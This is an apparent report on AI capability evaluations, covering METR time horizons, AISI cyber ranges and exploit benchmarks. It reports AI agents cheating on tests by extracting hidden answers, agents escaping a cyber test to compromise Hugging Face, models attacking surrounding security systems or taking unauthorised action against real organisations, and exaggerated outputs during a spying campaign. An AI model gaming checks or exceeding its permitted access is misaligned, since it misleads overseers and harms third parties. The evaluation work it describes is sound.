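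Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as this example would suggest. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a slope of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of about 58 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.41. The model could do some very long tasks but still failed many much shorter ones. Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability, so a reader needs both figures.

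### Results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. A later version added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. They noted that growth might have been faster since 2024.

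They also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, an older version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, although it gave up too early in half of them. (Its failures were on harder tasks, since it solved more of the easy ones.)

By January 2026 the best models were solving so many of the tasks that METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26. The table combines figures from the January suite with later results.

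| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
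| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Adding new tasks changed the estimates for models that METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 after METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. The first five rows of the table predate that correction.

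METR's own data yield doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, so a judge should ask which one a forecast uses. At 196 days, the figure for the whole period since 2019, the time horizon multiplies by 3.6 in a year. At 131 days it multiplies by 7, and at 89 days by 17.

The trend is still more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR picked tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope hardly changes. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast of when models will reach some level would be 3.3 doublings too early, or just under two years at the original rate. That error is serious for a company deciding about a model today but matters less to a government planning over a decade.

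### The ceiling of the test

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model has an even chance of doing each of the five, there is a 37.5% chance that it can do at least four or at most one, so the estimate depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

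The wide intervals are easy to overlook on a chart. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and the jump looked like a sharp acceleration. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real.

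METR extended its tests in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests with longer tasks can measure more capable models, but open-ended tasks again require human graders, who may disagree in ways that automatic scoring avoids.

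### How cheating moved one result from 11 hours to 270

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed what the final tests would check. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

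| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A scoring decision alone makes the highest figure at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

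Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering it never did. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a horizon partly depends on the instructions the model received.

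Whether to count cheating attempts as successes or failures should depend on the claim. Someone who wants to rule out a danger should count them as successes, because a time horizon that is short even then is reassuring, while someone who wants to show that the model has an ability should count them as failures. Cheating is also a skill, and an agent that can find hidden answers might be able to get around other controls.

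For GPT-5.6 Sol, the cautious figure is far beyond what the suite can measure, so METR could not use the horizon to rule anything out. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Outsiders can't check all of that evidence. METR also disclosed that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

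### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model can work before it breaks down. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might need half an hour. A long task is one where later steps depend on what happened earlier, such as tracking down a series of faults in a complicated program. An agent that spends a week solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore hasn't shown a week-long horizon. METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could have split the work.

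A 50% horizon also can't be used to predict how often the model will succeed at a particular job. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original suite. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed group, so even many retries would raise the share of tasks completed only from half to about two-thirds.

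Which success rate matters depends on the threat. A model trying to sabotage a project without being noticed may get only one chance, so the 80% horizon, or a higher one, is the better guide. For an attacker who can try again and recognise success, a 10% success rate may be enough. In the worked example, where the 50% horizon was one hour, the curve gives a 10% horizon of almost 13 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, no model could reach 99% without cheating.

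An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can replace someone for a working day. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people, changing goals, and results that a program can't score.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Critics have objected to rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but considers this premise flawed. A task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of typing, but it may be trivial for a computer. One of METR's tasks, a payment-processing program with a 3,000-word specification, takes experts nearly 24 hours on average, and much of that time could be spent working through the details.

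The data partly support METR's use of human time as a measure of difficulty. On the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and over a range that wide almost any sensible measure of difficulty would show a strong relationship. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

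This may explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024. Models in early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, and o1, released that December, reached about 40 minutes. Most of that rise fell within the range of task lengths where longer tasks were barely harder. Fithian recommends publishing any horizon with plots that show how closely human time tracks difficulty, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

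Another dispute is about how METR measured human completion times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the longer tasks, only 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded, and METR's original method leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If half the people finish a task in four hours and the other half give up after eight, the task counts as four hours long. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are and models look less capable.

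The people METR timed had never seen the code before, which biases the times in the other direction. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert doing the same work in a normal job would need. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon could therefore correspond to less than an hour of work by someone who knows the project. The newcomer's time may be the right unit for some threats, since an intruder in an unfamiliar computer network is also a newcomer.

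Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which Kwa and colleagues largely concede. Few of METR's tasks punish a mistake or limit resources, and none involves other agents. The researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved about as quickly on those as on the tidier ones. In later work, METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test, since code can pass every test and still not be worth using. These findings suggest that time horizons overstate what models can do in real work, but they don't show that progress is illusory.

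### Other kinds of work

In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Many of these reported only an overall score, so METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 to work out where the success curve crossed 50%. The paper warns that any single estimate is noisy.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
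| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | – | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Poor tools may explain some of the gap in computer use. On one of the two benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, where they could read the structure of the web page. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software tasks, which could matter for an agent that has to open accounts or buy services.

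The video results show that the method fails when longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about long videos are barely harder than questions about short ones. Similarly, o1's success on freelance programming jobs had no significant relationship to what the jobs paid. When length or price doesn't predict difficulty, METR recommends reporting the percentage of tasks solved instead.

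None of the nine benchmarks covers laboratory work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Records of real work provide another check on time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's suite that spring.

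Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap may come from whose working time is counted. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who already know the code, METR's factor of 5 to 18 would turn 2.2 hours into 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. Recent models have time horizons of about that length on METR's suite.

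Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A fixed difference in units can't explain that, but a change in the shape of the curve might. The March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so that horizon doubled roughly every five months. But the curve also became flatter, and the implied 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough calculations from two points each, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, they suggest that both sides could be right, if agents are completing more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

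Time horizons also leave out cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so beyond a few thousand dollars it was cheaper to pay a person. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and a model's own estimates. Budget matters for a threat model because an attack that is possible only with $1 million of computing is out of reach for most people.

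### What a horizon adds to a risk judgment

Time horizons let METR place models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one scale. Most tests can't be used for such comparisons. For example, a knowledge test that was hard in 2023 is useless for the models of 2026. Developers and governments can use the trend in horizons to decide when to prepare harder tests or stronger safeguards. A sudden jump above the trend is a reason to look more closely at a model, if the interval is narrow enough to show that the jump is real.

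A short horizon can help rule out threats in which the model acts alone. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR's 2025 evaluation considered automated AI research, models copying themselves outside anyone's control, and strategic sabotage, and estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Suppose one of these threats required one connected job that would take a skilled person 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the model would have about an 8% chance of completing it. That is reassuring if the model gets one chance, but less so if it can retry. The argument is strongest when the gap is very large, the test didn't limit the model's performance, and the real job is at least as messy as the test tasks.

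Such a rule-out doesn't last long. If horizons double every four months, an eightfold safety margin is gone in a year. On the newer suite, the best result rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in about eight months. Once a model reaches the longest horizon the suite can measure, the suite can no longer provide the upper limit that a rule-out needs. METR (2026) relied on five tasks and other evidence when it assessed, in September 2026, whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up research at Anthropic.

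A long horizon is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. It shows that the model can probably plan, use tools and recover from mistakes well enough for well-defined software work. It doesn't show that the model could obtain money, deceive people or stay hidden, because METR's tasks don't require any of that. The suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but a horizon measured only on cyber tasks is a better guide to hacking ability. A long horizon also doesn't show that the model could automate AI research, which has its own bottlenecks.

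A time horizon also can't measure uplift, because nobody in the test works with the model. METR timed people to measure how difficult the tasks are, so those people are not a comparison group. If two models both have a 12-hour horizon, a beginner might gain a great deal from one that explains its work and asks for missing details, but almost nothing from one that returns a finished program the beginner can't use. An expert who could already do the task would mainly save time. Only an uplift trial could show which of these users becomes more dangerous.

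## Cyberattack: from exercises to full attack simulations

Because an attack on a computer network happens entirely on computers, evaluators can build a copy of the target, let a model attack it and have a program check whether the attack worked. They don't need novices to do laboratory work or experts to grade written plans. As long as the model can't get out of the test network, they can also test the whole chain of steps, which nobody could ethically do with a dangerous virus.

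Cyber tests can be strong evidence that a model has a particular ability. They are weaker evidence of what it could do in a real attack, because a simulated network may be easier to break into than a defended one. Most also test a model working alone, so they don't show how much it would help a person.

### Short exercises

The cyber questions in WMDP test only what a model knows and have the same weaknesses as the benchmark's biology questions. Evaluators learn more from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the "flag") rather than pick the most plausible option from a list.

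The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty. Models' success rate at the second level, "apprentice", rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

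Even an expert-level exercise tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) adds that these exercises are unrealistic and rarely include the monitoring that defenders use. Evaluators also have to check how the model got the flag, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

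### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI turns results on short tasks into time horizons, much as METR does for software work, but focuses on the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says it is unclear whether their results reflect a new, faster trend.

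The revisions greatly change a forecast. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

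Those six tasks are also the main weakness of the estimate. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show where the newest models start to fail. AISI timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The choice of models matters less, because the doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do, so a developer shouldn't use these horizons to rule out a dangerous ability.

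### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Harder tests use flaws in real software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't authorised. Flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, called "zero-days", are especially valuable to attackers because no repair exists. A test that gives the model a known flaw measures only its ability to write an exploit.

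Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were nearly saturated.

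A test can saturate at a score well below 100%. One of the tests, ExploitGym, contains nearly 900 software flaws to exploit, but its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them let an attacker run code on the target. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. Without this correction, a model that had exploited every usable flaw would appear to have failed about a third of the test.

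The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. These figures come from real work, but there was no comparison group. The companies also had up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may simply have searched much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

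Experience with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

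### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model must explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

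In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Since three runs reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of complete attacks on this and two other ranges. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each true success rate, calculated with Wilson's method.

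| Range | Model | Complete runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
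| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

One complete run proves that an attack is possible, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliable the model is. Three successes in ten could come from a model that succeeds one time in nine or from one that usually succeeds. The improvement from three complete runs to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because chance would produce a gap that large about 37% of the time if the versions were equally good. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two complete runs for GPT-5.5 rather than the three that AISI reported in May, but a difference of one run means very little.

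Results on a long chain can also change quickly when the underlying skill changes slowly. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run. A model would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but the calculation shows why a model that never finishes may be only slightly worse than one that often does. Tracking success on individual steps as well as complete runs can give evaluators an earlier warning.

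According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a failed run on the range doesn't show whether the model lacks hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, had a similar problem. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

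The Last Ones is also easier than a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI planted a series of weaknesses that lead to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. But performance was still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so it would probably have completed more runs with a higher limit.

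### A harder network with no planted route

AISI built a range called Zero Energy to remove some of these weaknesses. The model was told to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research, and was given no hints. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not deliberately include a route to this goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, reviewed the design and found no complete route.

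Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

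In these runs, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, though they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this starting position as "assumed compromise". The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but poor evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

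The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to detect and respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could avoid a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test's lack of defenders matters little for an organisation that has old, unpatched systems and nobody monitoring them.

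Other evidence suggests that the missing defenders matter. The security company Irregular tests models separately on avoiding detection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded 52% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (51%), although it was much better at nearly everything else. An alert security team would have time to stop a model that takes 15 hours and hides no better than its predecessor. A range with a team of defenders would test this directly, and AISI has said it intends to add active defences.

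AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It also tested versions without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. An attacker using a public version would first have to get past those safeguards. Defenders don't have that protection against open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, and Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

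### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can do either of two things. The first is to discover zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, with no human help. The second is to work out new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against "hardened targets", when told only the general goal.

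On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, one above the High level it had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the most striking result in the announcement but also the least convincing. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Because those flaws were already public, the model could have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that such knowledge may have inflated the score.

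OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, so the zero-days are much better evidence of ability than the perfect score.

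The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it use up to 64 copies of itself. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

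Irregular's tests confirm the large improvement but not every part of OpenAI's conclusion. Irregular gave the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra exploited a browser flaw, Irregular had turned off the protection that normally contains such an attack.

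These findings are hard to reconcile with a threshold that requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI may have got stronger results by running more copies of the model for longer, but its public evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. It withheld their names to protect users, so outsiders can't check how well protected the products were. OpenAI also published no score separating High from Critical. Readers can be confident that Astra could compromise some hardened products by itself, but whether these amount to "many" is OpenAI's judgment.

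Zero Energy, which AISI reported three months later, is better evidence for the second route to Critical. Astra received a general goal, found its own way through a network with strong controls and used methods that AISI had not seen before. The router mistake and the lack of a security team still leave some doubt about whether the network was fully a "hardened target".

### What real attacks show

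Evidence from real attacks does not depend on how realistic a simulation is, but nobody controls the conditions and investigators see only part of what happened. For each attack, evaluators should ask what the AI system did, how much people helped, and whether the attack would have succeeded without the AI system.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude's output also exaggerated results and sometimes included login details that didn't work, so people had to check it.

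The campaign showed that a model could already carry out much of an intrusion against real organisations in 2025. It does not show that the attackers would have failed without the model, because a state-backed group probably had skilled hackers already. The group's main gain may have been in scale. If the model does 80% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five times as many attacks, or ten times as many at 90%. That holds only if labour is the limiting factor and checking the model's claims doesn't take up the time saved. The percentages are also Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders had little technical detail to check it against.

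In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber test based on ExploitGym and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. No person had told them to attack the company, although the test required them to develop exploits and OpenAI had supplied the tools and computing power.

This is strong evidence that agents of that generation could break into a live company without human direction. It is also unusually clear that the attack would not have happened without the agents. But no human attacker was involved, so the incident can't show how much the same models would help a criminal. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. One success by hundreds of cooperating agents is also weak evidence of how often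 a single agent would succeed.

OpenAI used the incident to design a new test, in which agents facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But later in September, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. Good behaviour in a test modelled on one incident may not carry over to a different situation. In an incident at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

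News reports now describe many attacks as AI-assisted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases are not evidence of uplift without an account of what the AI system contributed.

### Few trials with people

Researchers have published very few controlled trials of whether AI makes people better at cyberattacks. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. In one of the few human studies, done for *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta had 62 employees, about half of them security experts, attempt hacking exercises first without its Llama 3 model and then with it. Meta found no statistically significant gain. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have affected the results. Results for a 2024 model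 also don't show what current models can do.

Cyber uplift matters less to the overall judgment than biological uplift, because a model that can complete an attack alone doesn't need a skilled user. A beginner would still have to bypass the model's safeguards, find a way into the target and avoid being caught. An expert might use the model to attack more targets, or help it past obstacles it can't overcome alone.

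A trial could measure how much a model helps beginners and professional security testers by randomly assigning people of each type to attack a defended cyber range with or without it, and recording how many finish, how long they take and how many alarms they set off. If everyone with the model finished and nobody without it did, four participants with the model and four without would be enough for significance at the usual 5% level. Detecting smaller differences would require more participants, but researchers could reset the network after each attempt and would not have to wait eight weeks for cells to grow.

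## AI that acts on its own: automated research and self-replication

The threats covered so far involve a person who wants to do harm and may get help from AI, but automated AI research and self-replication could be dangerous even if no one wants to do harm. If AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, new abilities could arrive faster than companies and governments could test for them. If a system could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keep the copies running, people might not be able to shut it down.

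To judge the threat from automated research, evaluators need to know how fast AI would be improving if researchers had no AI help, which nobody can observe. For self-replication, they need to know whether a system could get computers and money and stay running while people tried to stop it. They can't learn either by giving the system to half of a group of attackers and comparing the two halves.

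A model can also speed up research as soon as its developer starts using it internally, whereas attackers can't use it until they have access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. A company that runs tests only before a public release would not test a model like that.

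### What the thresholds require

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

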